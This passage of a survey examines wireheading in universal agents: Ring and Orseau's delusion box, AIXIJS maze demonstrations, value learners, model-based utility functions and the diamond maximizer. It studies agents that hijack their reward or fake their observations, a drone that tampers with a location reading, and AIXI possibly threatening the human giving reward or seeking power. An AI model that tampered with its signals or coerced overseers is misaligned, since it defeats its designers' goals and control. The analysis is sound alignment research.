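They split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, with its factories and paperclips. In each cycle *t* it produces an observation $o^e_t$. Before this reaches the agent, it passes through the delusion box, which applies a function $d_t$ to it, so that the agent actually receives

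$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses the function through its actions. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$, where $d_t$ is a short program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box initially leaves everything unchanged, but the agent could later program it to turn every image upside down, or to output a 1 forever, whatever happens in the world. The inner environment has no access to the program the box is running.

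The box stands for any way an agent could control what it perceives, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find one, because it would have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings.

They then compare four universal agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

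| Agent | Utility | Weight of the future |
|---|---|---|
| reward agent | the reward received in each cycle, between 0 and 1 | all cycles count equally up to a fixed horizon |
| goal-seeking agent | 1 in the cycle in which its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | each cycle of delay halves the value |
| prediction-seeking agent | 1 for each input it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | as for the reward agent |
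| knowledge-seeking agent | minus the total prior weight of the programs it has not ruled out | only the result at a fixed future cycle counts |

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they do not claim the rigour of theorems and proofs throughout. They also assume that the agent has already explored and come to believe that a box is as likely to exist as the argument requires. At first, the agent does not know that its actions have two parts. The results therefore describe what an agent would do once it strongly suspected that it had a box, but they do not show that every agent would find out.

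That gap could matter for some agents. Under the dogmatic prior described earlier, AIXI might never try the box because it expects to lose all reward if it does. An agent with this prior still wants only reward but is mistaken about how to get it.

### When the reward agent uses the box

The reward agent's best program for the box replaces the reward with 1, the highest possible value. To find out when the agent will run this program, Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the agent's gain from using the box with a high estimate of its gain from not using it.

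Let $P(DB)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per cycle that it expects if there is a box but it leaves the box alone. If it uses the box and the box exists, it receives 1. If the box does not exist, the attempt may earn something or nothing, and the low estimate puts this at nothing. The value of using the box is then at least

$$P(DB)\cdot 1.$$

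Now suppose that the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it receives $\bar r$. If there is no box, the most it could possibly receive is 1, and the high estimate allows it this much. The value of not using the box is then at most

$$P(DB)\cdot\bar r + (1-P(DB))\cdot 1 = 1-P(DB)\,(1-\bar r).$$

The agent certainly uses the box if the low estimate for using it exceeds the high estimate for abstaining:

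$$P(DB) > 1-P(DB)\,(1-\bar r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 by honest work will use the box once it is more than 1/1.5, or about 67 percent, sure that it has one. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, because it has less to gain from the box. The threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is below 1, so only an agent that already gets the maximum reward has no reason to use the box.

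The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both estimates are biased towards abstaining. They assume that if the box doesn't exist, an agent that tries to use it earns nothing, while one that works honestly earns the full 1. If honest work instead earns $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt still earns nothing, then using the box is worth $P(DB)$ and abstaining is worth $\bar r$. The thresholds then fall to 50 and 90 percent.

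They may fall much further, because the instruction to the box is separate from the ordinary action, so the agent could keep working while it tried the box. If there was no box, the instruction might do nothing, and the agent would earn $\bar r$ as usual. Trying the box would then be worth $P(DB)+(1-P(DB))\,\bar r$, which exceeds $\bar r$ for any probability above zero.

The bound can be loose, as the paperclip maker shows. Its reward is 0.6 per cycle, so Ring and Orseau's condition gives a threshold of 1/1.4, or 71 percent. But with 100 cycles left, the threshold for trying to rig the counter was about 1.5 percent.

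The reward agent can overwrite its reward and leave the camera image unchanged, so it still sees and understands the world. Ring and Orseau compare its behavior to human drug use but note that the agent, unlike the human, keeps its ability to reason. They add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code, would not prevent an agent from using the box. If so, replacing AIXI with a computable successor, such as the Gödel machine that Armstrong's 2012 draft suggested, would not by itself avoid the problem.

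### Why a goal without reward is not enough

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, and its designers write its goal into its utility function. It still uses the delusion box, because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the observations alone.

Suppose that the goal is to see a full crate of paperclips, and that the shortest sequence of observations that meets it is 3 cycles long. By honest work the agent would need 13 cycles. Each cycle of delay halves the value, so faking the observations is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-3}$ and working for them is worth at most $2^{-13}$. The agent uses the box if

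$$P(DB) > 2^{\,3-13} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

In general, the exponent is the length of the shortest satisfying sequence minus the number of cycles that honest work takes, so each additional cycle of work halves the suspicion the agent needs before it cheats. The agent is therefore especially likely to use the box for goals that are hard to achieve in the world. If the honest route were as short as the fake one, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason to cheat.

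The prediction-seeking agent also ends up using the delusion box, but for a different reason. Each time it makes a wrong prediction, it can discard at least half of the remaining weight of its hypotheses, so the number of errors it makes before it settles on the true program is at most about $-\log_2$ of that program's prior weight. Suppose the true program has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, while all programs that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16. The agent may need about 1,000 errors to learn how its world works, but only about 4 to learn that it has a box. Once programs with a box make up most of the remaining weight, it tells the box to output something perfectly predictable, after which it makes no more errors and learns nothing more about the world.

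Unlike the reward agent, both of these agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people.

The same reasoning applies to any goal that depends only on observations. An agent with a delusion box can produce any sequence of observations, including the one its utility function ranks highest. The inner environment cannot offer anything better and may take longer. The agent might leave the box unused if the world happened to provide those observations without any effort on its part, but it would never do so because it preferred to observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau describe such agents as "not inherently interested in the environment".

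Their result is therefore narrower than the term "goal-seeking agent" suggests. It shows that removing the reward signal is not enough if the goal is still a function of the inputs. It does not cover an agent whose utility function counts the clips in its model of the world. Bill Hibbard proposed utility functions of roughly that sort in response to the delusion box.

### The knowledge seeker

The fourth agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Its utility is $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history *h*. This weight falls as the agent learns.

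This agent could not satisfy itself with a box, for example by showing itself a long and complicated string of symbols, because a program is consistent with a history if it outputs the agent's observations *when given the agent's actions*, and those actions include the instructions to the box. Suppose the agent observes 1011. If the bits came from the inner environment, and the agent had thought all sixteen possibilities equally likely, it can discard fifteen sixteenths of the weight. If it had told the box to output 1011, every program with a working box would have produced the same string, so the agent cannot discard any of them.

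Using the box therefore lets the agent rule out only the programs that have no box. The weight of the remaining programs can't fall below the combined weight of all programs that have one, which is 1/16 with the numbers used above. Observing the inner environment without the box could in principle reduce the weight towards $2^{-1000}$, the weight of the true program alone, so an agent that wants the lowest possible weight will do that instead.

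Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box, which allows for occasional use, perhaps to confirm that the box is there. Their argument concerns an optimal agent that knows the true environment when it plans, although its utility still depends on how many programs the history rules out. They expect an agent that must learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

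They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent AI. This may be right if the only concern is whether the agent deceives itself. People who want paperclips, or a cure for a disease, would have little use for it, since it would pursue those aims only as far as doing so taught it something. The agent shows that a universal agent can have a goal that it cannot satisfy by faking its inputs, but this is only one goal, and the orthogonality argument requires a method that works for almost any goal.

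It is also doubtful whether this goal is about the world in the required sense. The utility depends on the history alone, so like any other history utility, it assigns the same value to two worlds that produce the same history. The agent explores the world because it can find surprises there.

Other utility functions over histories avoid the box in less interesting ways. An agent that gets one point each time it chooses "make" has no use for the box, because changing its observations earns it no more points, but it doesn't care about paperclips either. Another utility function could include the counter's reading only in cycles when the agent leaves the box off. That would work for a box whose controls the designers can identify, but the agent could still tamper with the counter. The designers would have to list every way of cheating in advance, whereas the knowledge seeker needs no such list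 because it can already tell from its own hypotheses which observations it has dictated.

An agent can therefore resist the delusion box even if its utility function is not about paperclips, sand grains or anything else in particular. One would expect an agent with a goal about the external world to resist the box, but resistance does not show that an agent has such a goal.

### Wireheading in a small maze

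A computer program can simulate a simple version of the reward agent's choice. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a collection of AIXI-like agents that run in a web browser. They use a limited set of hypotheses about small mazes and plan a few moves ahead by sampling possible futures. The standard maze is a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent has to find a dispenser, a single tile that gives a reward three times out of four.

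To demonstrate wireheading, in which an agent takes over its reward signal instead of doing the intended task, Aslanides adds a tile to a similar maze. Stepping on the tile lets the agent modify its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest integer the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six moves ahead. At first it explores the maze and looks for the dispenser, as its designer intended. Once the tile is within six moves, it abandons the search and goes straight there. Afterwards it has no reason to prefer any action to another, since they all yield the same maximal reward.

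This demonstration was meant as an illustration, not as a test of a disputed prediction. An agent can only plan a route to the tile if its model already includes what the tile does, so the demonstration leaves open whether an agent would discover such a trick for itself. The size of the prize also guarantees the outcome. If the dispenser paid 100 per move, six moves would earn 600, and a chance of one in ten trillion of getting $10^{16}$ even once would be worth more. In Ring and Orseau's version, no reward can exceed 1, so the agent's choice cannot rest on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

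The demonstration is more useful for showing how the agent behaved earlier. Until the tile came within range, an observer would have seen the agent searching diligently for the dispenser and might have concluded that it wanted to find the dispenser, but its utility function was the same before and after.

In another experiment from the same collection, Aslanides gave several knowledge-seeking agents the chance to observe a source of noise. Two of them, which seek inputs they cannot predict, kept observing the noise and stopped exploring. A third, whose utility measures how much its beliefs change, explored normally.

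Like the two agents that got stuck, Ring and Orseau's agent chooses actions that make its inputs hard to predict. In their framework every hypothesis is a deterministic program, so a program that predicts heads is a different hypothesis from one that predicts tails. Each toss of a fair coin could then rule out about half of the remaining weight. An agent that tries to rule out as much as possible might therefore keep watching the coin, which would be real and outside the agent, but not what its designers had hoped it would study.

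## The view that a utility function over the modelled world gives other goals

The critics' case applies to agents that add up a reward signal, but many people who worry about paperclip maximizers never had such agents in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for instance, defines the "goal system" of an advanced AI as a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, an idea it credits to Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard. It explicitly excludes reward maximizers because they may hijack their own reward.

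Since 2011, several people have tried to write such a function into a universal agent. They mostly keep AIXI's way of learning and planning but replace its sum of rewards with a utility function. Some define this function over the agent's history, and others define it over the hidden workings of the programs that might have produced that history.

### Utilities over histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reward maximizers built by people will alter their surroundings to get reward, whether or not this achieves what the people wanted. One alternative he considers is the observation-utility maximizer. It has a utility function *u* that assigns a value to each complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes over its lifetime. In cycle *k* it takes the action

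$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h} P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\;u(h).$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, and *P* is the probability that the agent's whole life will be *h* if it now takes action $a_k$. No reward appears in the formula. The designers have to supply *u* before the agent starts.

In the small paperclip factory, each cycle has two possible actions and eleven possible counter readings, so a lifetime of 100 cycles has $22^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{134}$. Nobody could list the values of these histories one by one, so the utility function has to be a rule, and the rule has to assign sensible values to histories that its writers never imagined.

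A variant of AIXI posted online in 2012 makes the same change directly in Hutter's formula, replacing the bracketed sum of rewards with $u(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)$. The researcher who proposed it compared AIXI to someone trying to make the bars on a screen as high as possible without connecting them to anything else. If a man gives the reward by pressing a button, AIXI could threaten or replace him. A utility function over histories could instead refer to patterns in what the agent does and sees.

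She noted that AIXI is a special case. She also thought that writing a utility function was strictly safer than giving rewards, but strictly harder, because Bob can decide what to reward as he goes along. She is right that it is harder, but it is safer only in the sense that designers with more options can always fall back on giving rewards. A badly chosen utility function could easily be worse than Bob's rewards. For instance, one that penalizes cheating is only as good as the designers' list of ways to cheat.

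### Learning which utility function is right

Dewey also describes the value learner, an agent that doesn't need one finished utility function at the start. Its designers give it a pool of candidates and a rule for how likely each candidate is to be the right one in the light of the history. The agent then averages over the pool:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h} P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{u} P(u\mid h)\;u(h).$$

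The new factor $P(u\mid h)$ is the weight that candidate *u* would have at the end of history *h*. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings its owner a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the owner is at home or at work, and the drone should update when it learns which. Suppose the owner is at work with probability 0.8. Flights to the house always succeed, while flights to the office succeed half the time. A drone that checks the owner's location and then flies there can expect a score of

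$$0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 1=0.6.$$

Suppose the drone could also tamper with the location reading. If the designers' rule treats the reading as accurate, the drone should change it to "home" and deliver the sandwich to an empty house, which scores 1. This is wireheading again, except that the drone tampers with a location reading instead of a reward.

The result changes if $P(u\mid h)$ treats the reading as evidence. The history includes the drone's own tampering, and a reading the drone has set itself is no evidence of where the owner is, so the probability of "home" stays at 0.2. After tampering, the drone's best option is to fly to the office, for an expected utility of 0.4. This is less than the 0.6 it expects without tampering, so it leaves the reading alone. Much therefore depends on whether the designers can specify what the agent's observations imply about the right goal.

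Dewey concludes that value learners are in some ways easier to design than the alternatives. When Tyler (2011) posted the abstract to a newsgroup, one reader replied that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines and didn't seem to know it. The reply is partly right, because whatever evidence shifts the weights partly functions as a reward signal. But unlike a reward maximizer, the sandwich drone with the better rule doesn't aim for any particular reading.

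*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* credits both Dewey and Hibbard with utility functions over states of affairs. This describes Dewey's proposal only loosely, because every candidate utility function in his pool depends only on the history and so cannot take account of hidden facts.

### Moving the utility inside the sum

Another proposal from 2012 avoids that limit with a utility function of the form $u(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)$, which assigns a value to an environment program *q* together with the agent's actions. The program and actions determine everything that happens in the agent's world, including hidden facts.

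Such a function has to go inside AIXI's sum over programs, and the way to put it there is to move the rewards in first. If *R* is the total future reward in one possible sequence of actions and percepts, all the programs that output the sequence share it, so

$$R\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}=\sum_{q}R\;2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Nothing has changed yet, and the agent is still AIXI. However, every program now has its own copy of *R* beside its own weight, and a designer can replace each copy with a value that depends on the program. The percepts no longer need to contain a reward, so the full rule becomes

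$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1\dots o_m}u(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The capital *U* is still the universal Turing machine, and the agent learns and plans as AIXI does.

In the paperclip factory, let *u* be one tenth of the number of clips that the agent makes in program *q*, so that it is on the same scale as the reward. If the agent knows *q* and has one cycle left, the formula compares

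$$\text{make: } 0.6\times 2^{-\ell(q)}\qquad\text{rig: } 0\times 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The weight is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it does not affect the choice. This agent makes clips, whereas AIXI compared 0.6 with 1 and rigged the counter.

Uncertainty about the counter doesn't lead this version to rig it either. AIXI would try rigging it given a 1 in 33 chance of success. In this version, "rig" scores 0 both in the program where it works and in the program where it fails, so its expected score is 0 however likely it is to work.

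The agent will even pay to prevent a problem that its observations could never reveal. Suppose the counter has been showing 6 for a long time, and two programs are left. In one of them, with a probability of 90 percent, everything is in order. In the other, the wire has run out and the counter has stuck at 6. The agent can keep choosing "make", or it can spend one cycle on a service, which restores the wire and the counter but produces no clips and a reading of 0. With 100 cycles left, the options look like this:

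| Choice | Expected clips | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| make throughout | 540 | 60 |
| service, then make | 594 | 59.4 |

An agent with the new utility function chooses the service. AIXI would not choose it even if it were certain that the tray was empty, because the readings are the same in both programs.

The researcher who worked out this construction wrote that it removes any danger of wireheading. The utility function only has to compute what happens in a given program under given actions and rate how desirable that is. The researcher who proposed the history version disagreed. She thought the construction would help only if someone could specify which programs contain delusion boxes and agents that have deceived themselves.

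Her objection seems too strong. A delusion box changes what the agent sees without changing the number of clips, so a function that counts clips correctly needs no list of such boxes. But counting correctly requires identifying the real clips. A program with a delusion box might well contain both real clips and a detailed picture of clips for the box to display, and the formula doesn't specify how to find the real ones in a program whose format nobody chose. The construction does establish that AIXI's formalism can include a goal about hidden facts, and that including one doesn't make the agent worse at prediction or planning.

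### Hibbard's learned models

*Model-based Utility Functions*, which Hibbard wrote in reply to Ring and Orseau and to Dewey, approaches the same idea from the designer's side. Hibbard starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. His concern for them depends on this mental model, not on what he currently observes. Watching a film changes what he observes, but he recognizes it as make-believe and does not revise his beliefs about the dogs. He wants artificial agents to have motives that are based on a model of the world in the same way.

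His agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history. AIXI keeps every deterministic program that fits, but Hibbard prefers a single program that can contain chance events, and he picks the one that best explains the history *h*:

$$\lambda(h):=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

$P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that *q* would produce the agent's observations, given its actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$, barely more than the 0.125 given by a fair-coin program. If the agent then observes 80 ones in 100 cycles, the first program gives those observations about $2^{27.8}$ times the probability that the fair-coin program does, so it has more posterior weight even if it is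 27 bits longer.

In the second step the agent computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program, $q_0$. It usually cannot be sure what these states are, so it averages over the possible sequences of states *z*:

$$u(h):=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,\,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

The function $u_{q_0}$ measures how good each sequence of internal states is. In the paperclip factory, it could be the number of clips in the tray.

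Relying on one model can lead an agent to the wrong choice. In the stuck-counter example, the most probable program is the one in which everything works. An agent that considered only this program would expect 600 clips without a service and 594 with one, so it would skip the service. It would choose correctly only if a single program included the 10 percent chance of a breakdown among its own random events, because the average over *z* would then include it.

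The designers write the utility function before the agent has a model, so Hibbard has them include specifications that the agent later matches to its model. A utility function might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with John Smith specified by name, address, physical description and photographs. Until the agent has learned enough, it follows a temporary training function that rewards learning. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps searching.

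He distinguishes three situations according to what the designers know:

- They know the environment completely, as in chess, and can program the model and the utility function in advance.
- They know something about the environment, but it is too complex to program. He places the physical world here and expects specifications to work.
- They know nothing about it, in which case a model-based utility function is impossible.

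A pure universal agent is in the third situation. Hibbard replies that reward maximizers are no better off, because their designers must already know that the reward signal accurately reflects what the agent should be doing, which is substantial knowledge about the environment. This is a good reply to anyone who recommends rewards as the simpler choice. It doesn't help someone who wants a universal agent with a goal about paperclips, though it may suggest that the designers of such an agent should be allowed to use some knowledge of physics.

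### Why the agent leaves the delusion box alone

Hibbard tests the proposal on two toy worlds. The first has three bits that change in a regular pattern, usually repeating every seven cycles, with a 1 percent chance in each cycle that one of the bits is reversed. The agent observes two of the bits and guesses the third in each cycle. Its utility is 1 if the guess is correct. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it set its two observations to any values.

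The agent can work out what the box does by switching it on for a few cycles and then off. The pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached if the box had stayed off, so the count must be stored somewhere other than in the agent's observations. The agent learns a model with three hidden bits, and the specification "the variable that is not observed" refers to the third.

While the box is off, the agent can guess perfectly, because the unobserved bit always equals one of the observed bits from the previous cycle. With the box on, it has to extrapolate from the last real observation. After 69 cycles, the chance that no reversal has occurred is slightly below one half, and the agent's guesses approach chance accuracy. The agent predicts this decline, so it leaves the box off.

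In his other example, the agent does observe the bit that matters. The bit keeps its value for four cycles and then takes a new one at random. The agent has to predict it one cycle ahead, which it can do with certainty three times out of four and with even odds the fourth time, so it averages 0.875. It could use the box to make its observation always match its prediction. But the specification refers to the bit in the world, so the agent's average would drop to 0.5 if the box were always on.

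So the agent avoids the box because it needs information, not because it objects to false observations as such. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, and its utility function gives it no other reason to. This exception looks harmless, because a paperclip maker that knew exactly what its machine would do could receive false observations and still make as many clips.

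A more serious limitation is that the agent's actions in both examples have no effect on the hidden bits. The agent only has to guess them correctly, so it has no reason to change the world, as an agent with the goal of making paperclips would. Hibbard also says that he offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

### When waiting is always better

A formula for choosing the best action is useful only if a best action exists. One always exists if there are finitely many policies to compare, as in a limited lifetime, and their values are finite, but one might not exist if the lifetime is unlimited.

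Suppose an agent chooses in each cycle whether to wait or to stop. If it stops in cycle *n*, its utility is $1-1/n$, and if it never stops, its utility is 0. Stopping in cycle 10 is worth 0.9 and in cycle 100 is worth 0.99, and stopping one cycle later is always better. If the agent always takes the action that keeps the best prospects open, it waits in every cycle and gets a utility of 0. A paperclip maker might have this problem if it could always build a larger factory before making its first clip.

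Planning a fixed number of cycles ahead doesn't solve the problem. An agent that looks 100 cycles ahead plans to stop at the last cycle it considers, but that point moves one cycle later every cycle, so the agent keeps postponing and never stops.

The 2012 construction with $u(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)$ deals with this by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that if a series of lives agree with a particular life for longer and longer before departing from it, their utilities must approach the utility of that life. In the waiting example, the lives in which the agent stops in cycle 10, 100 or 1,000 agree for longer and longer with the life in which it waits forever. Their utilities approach 1, but waiting forever has utility 0, so the function is not continuous.

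If the utility function is continuous for every program and its values stay between fixed limits, then a best policy exists and choosing one action at a time will find it. The proof takes a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound, and shows that these policies converge to the one the agent follows. By continuity, their utilities converge to that policy's utility for each program. At any stage, the utilities may still be far from that policy's for some programs, but the combined weight of those programs shrinks towards zero, and because the utilities are bounded, so does their effect on the total.

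Designers who dislike the condition can settle for a nearly optimal policy. If they accept a loss of up to 0.01, the agent in the waiting example can commit at the start to stopping in cycle 100. It has to keep that commitment even though waiting a little longer will again be better in cycle 100.

### Why the number of paperclips needs a limit

The requirement that utilities be bounded matters even more, because without it the agent may be unable to compare any actions. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that assigns some probability to every computable environment that fits its data. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

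The reason is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Each additional bit halves a program's weight under the universal prior, but a few more bits can turn a program that prints $10^{100}$ into one that prints $10^{10^{100}}$. De Blanc makes this exact by considering the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs. For any computable function of *n*, including one based on how improbable the programs are, this number exceeds the function's value for infinitely many *n*. Utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1 in infinitely many environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

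*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

In that second paper, de Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable of his assumptions. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. He lists several ways to avoid the difficulty: a utility function that does not depend on perceptions alone, a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or a bounded one. He thinks using a bounded function may be the simplest.

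De Blanc says that his proof would not apply to a goal about paperclips, but that it might be possible to extend it. An extension seems likely for a utility function that counts clips inside programs, because a short program can put an extremely large number of clips on its work tape as easily as it can print a number that large.

Goals about hidden facts may be even more exposed to the problem of unbounded utility. An agent with a limited lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts has finitely many possible histories, so any function that gives each history a finite value has a highest value. This protects the version of the proposal that defines utility over histories, but not the version that defines it over what programs contain, since infinitely many programs can fit the same history. Even with one cycle left, there is no limit to the number of paperclips a program might contain.

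"Maximize the number of paperclips" is therefore not quite a possible goal for a universal agent of this type. It needs a bounded substitute. One option is

$$u=1-2^{-n/600},$$

where *n* is the number of clips. This gives 0.5 for 600 clips and 0.75 for 1,200, and it always prefers more clips to fewer without ever reaching 1. It does change the agent's attitude to risk. The agent prefers a certain 600 clips, worth 0.5, to an even chance of 1,200 or none, worth 0.375, although the expected number of clips is the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can probably live with this, since an agent that always wants more paperclips is close enough to Bostrom's example.

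### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter give the most rigorous treatment of general utility functions in AIXI's setting. They are motivated partly by safety. They say AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, and they want a universal agent whose final goal users can specify and replace. They also note that today's leading AI systems are trained mostly by predicting text, which makes reward a less obvious starting point than it used to be.

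Replacing the reward sum with a utility function exposes a problem. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. A program may output percepts for 50 cycles and then compute forever without producing another. No algorithm can tell in general which programs will do this, so nobody can remove them beforehand. Suppose that after some history, programs with 50 percent of the remaining weight predict that the next percept will be 0, programs with 40 percent predict a 1, and programs with the other 10 percent predict nothing. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to only 0.9.

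When the goal is a discounted sum of rewards, the standard method counts the rewards up to the point where a program stops producing output and adds nothing afterwards. A utility function that assigns values to endless histories does not determine what value to give a history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret the missing 10 percent.

A hypothesis may assign the possible continuations of a history a total probability of less than one. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. A history can then end, so the designers have to assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. The missing probability can also be interpreted as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the hypothesis doesn't specify how. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations.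 Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule, the Choquet integral, which values each policy by the least favourable distribution.

The choice can reverse the agent's decision, as one of their examples shows. In each cycle the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has an even chance of ending the environment's output before the reward arrives. The first reward counts half, the next a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$. Let *V* be the value of always taking the risk. If silence is death, then

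$$V=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\left(2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12V\right),\quad\text{so}\quad V=\tfrac23,$$

and the agent plays safe. If silence is ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every cycle, which is worth 1 in total. This replaces the 0 in the equation:

$$V=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\left(2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12V\right),\quad\text{so}\quad V=\tfrac43.$$

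Now the supposedly pessimistic rule makes the agent take the risk every time, because the worst future it can imagine is still better than death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree with each other and with the standard value when a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative.

They know of no strong argument that when a hypothesis stops responding, there tends to be a real chance of death. They also don't claim that treating this as ignorance justifies assuming the worst. If a universal agent had a goal about paperclips, someone would have to decide how many paperclips there are in a world whose program has stopped responding.

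### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

Their proof that an optimal policy exists covers utility functions that assign values to both finite and infinite histories. It requires the same kind of continuity as before, and they use a similar waiting example to explain why this is necessary. This condition excludes goals that depend on the whole infinite future, such as keeping a counter at 6 forever. It allows any goal for which a long enough finite history nearly determines the utility, including suitably discounted sums of rewards.

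Continuity also solves de Blanc's problem in this setting. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous function over histories is bounded, so the expected utilities are always finite. Continuity does not guarantee this for functions that depend on the internal workings of programs, so boundedness must be required separately.

The optimal agent remains incomputable, as expected of a generalized AIXI. But Wyeth and Hutter find that under the ignorance interpretation, a procedure can approximate the value of the best policy from below, with estimates that improve over time and never exceed the true value. This requires a utility function that is never negative and can itself be approximated from below. Nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. The agent also can't determine the best action from these estimates, because the estimate for a rejected action might still rise.

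Under the death interpretation, even this much is not generally possible if some rewards are negative. The agent suffers no further losses once a program stops producing output, so discovering that the program does produce more can lower the value, and earlier estimates may have been too high. Treating silence as ignorance therefore has a slight advantage in computability, which surprised Wyeth and Hutter. They describe their analysis as exploratory and leave larger classes of utility functions for later work.

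All of these theorems concern utilities over histories, not hidden facts. Wyeth and Hutter say their framework covers the earlier proposals, and a designer could fit a function of what happens inside programs into the framework by averaging it over the programs that fit each history. But then the designer has to count the clips before the theorem applies.

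## The view that goals about the world cannot yet be written into such an agent

Nobody has written a rule that counts the paperclips inside an arbitrary program. People who see this as the main obstacle can accept that AIXI's formula has room for a goal about hidden facts. They argue that someone still has to write that goal as an actual function, and that nobody knows how to do this, even for a very simple goal and with unlimited computing power.

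### The diamond maximizer

Their standard example is diamond, because chemistry defines it more precisely than a paperclip. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem of describing a program that, run on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. He counts a carbon atom as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines the utility of a history of the universe as the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way. An earlier version of the page said three neighbours, until a reader asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an agent with the uncorrected goal would have tried to make as much graphite as possible.

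The goal is deliberately simple. Many people think it is hard to give an AI human values because those values are complicated. Diamond is not complicated, so any remaining difficulty must have another source. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

Yudkowsky also describes a simplified version in which the agent runs on a computer outside the world's reach and meets no other agents like itself. He thinks the main remaining difficulty in that case is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a world model whose form is not known in advance. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* traces this to two kinds of ignorance. Designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks, or they may know what diamond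 is but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

### Why AIXI's hypotheses block the goal

One side of the 2012 debate about AIXI's sense data pointed out that designers know an environment program predicts percepts, but don't know what its internal symbols stand for. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But that part could have any format.

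In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict AIXI's percepts by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then inducing that civilization to make the predictions. To determine the amount of diamond from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, and interpret its thoughts. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there was near AIXI.

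Arbital's claim that AIXI's goals can only be functions of its sensory data is therefore right about the goal functions that anyone can currently write down, but the formalism allows others. Neither Arbital nor Soares proves that a general rule for finding diamond is impossible.

### AIXI-atomic

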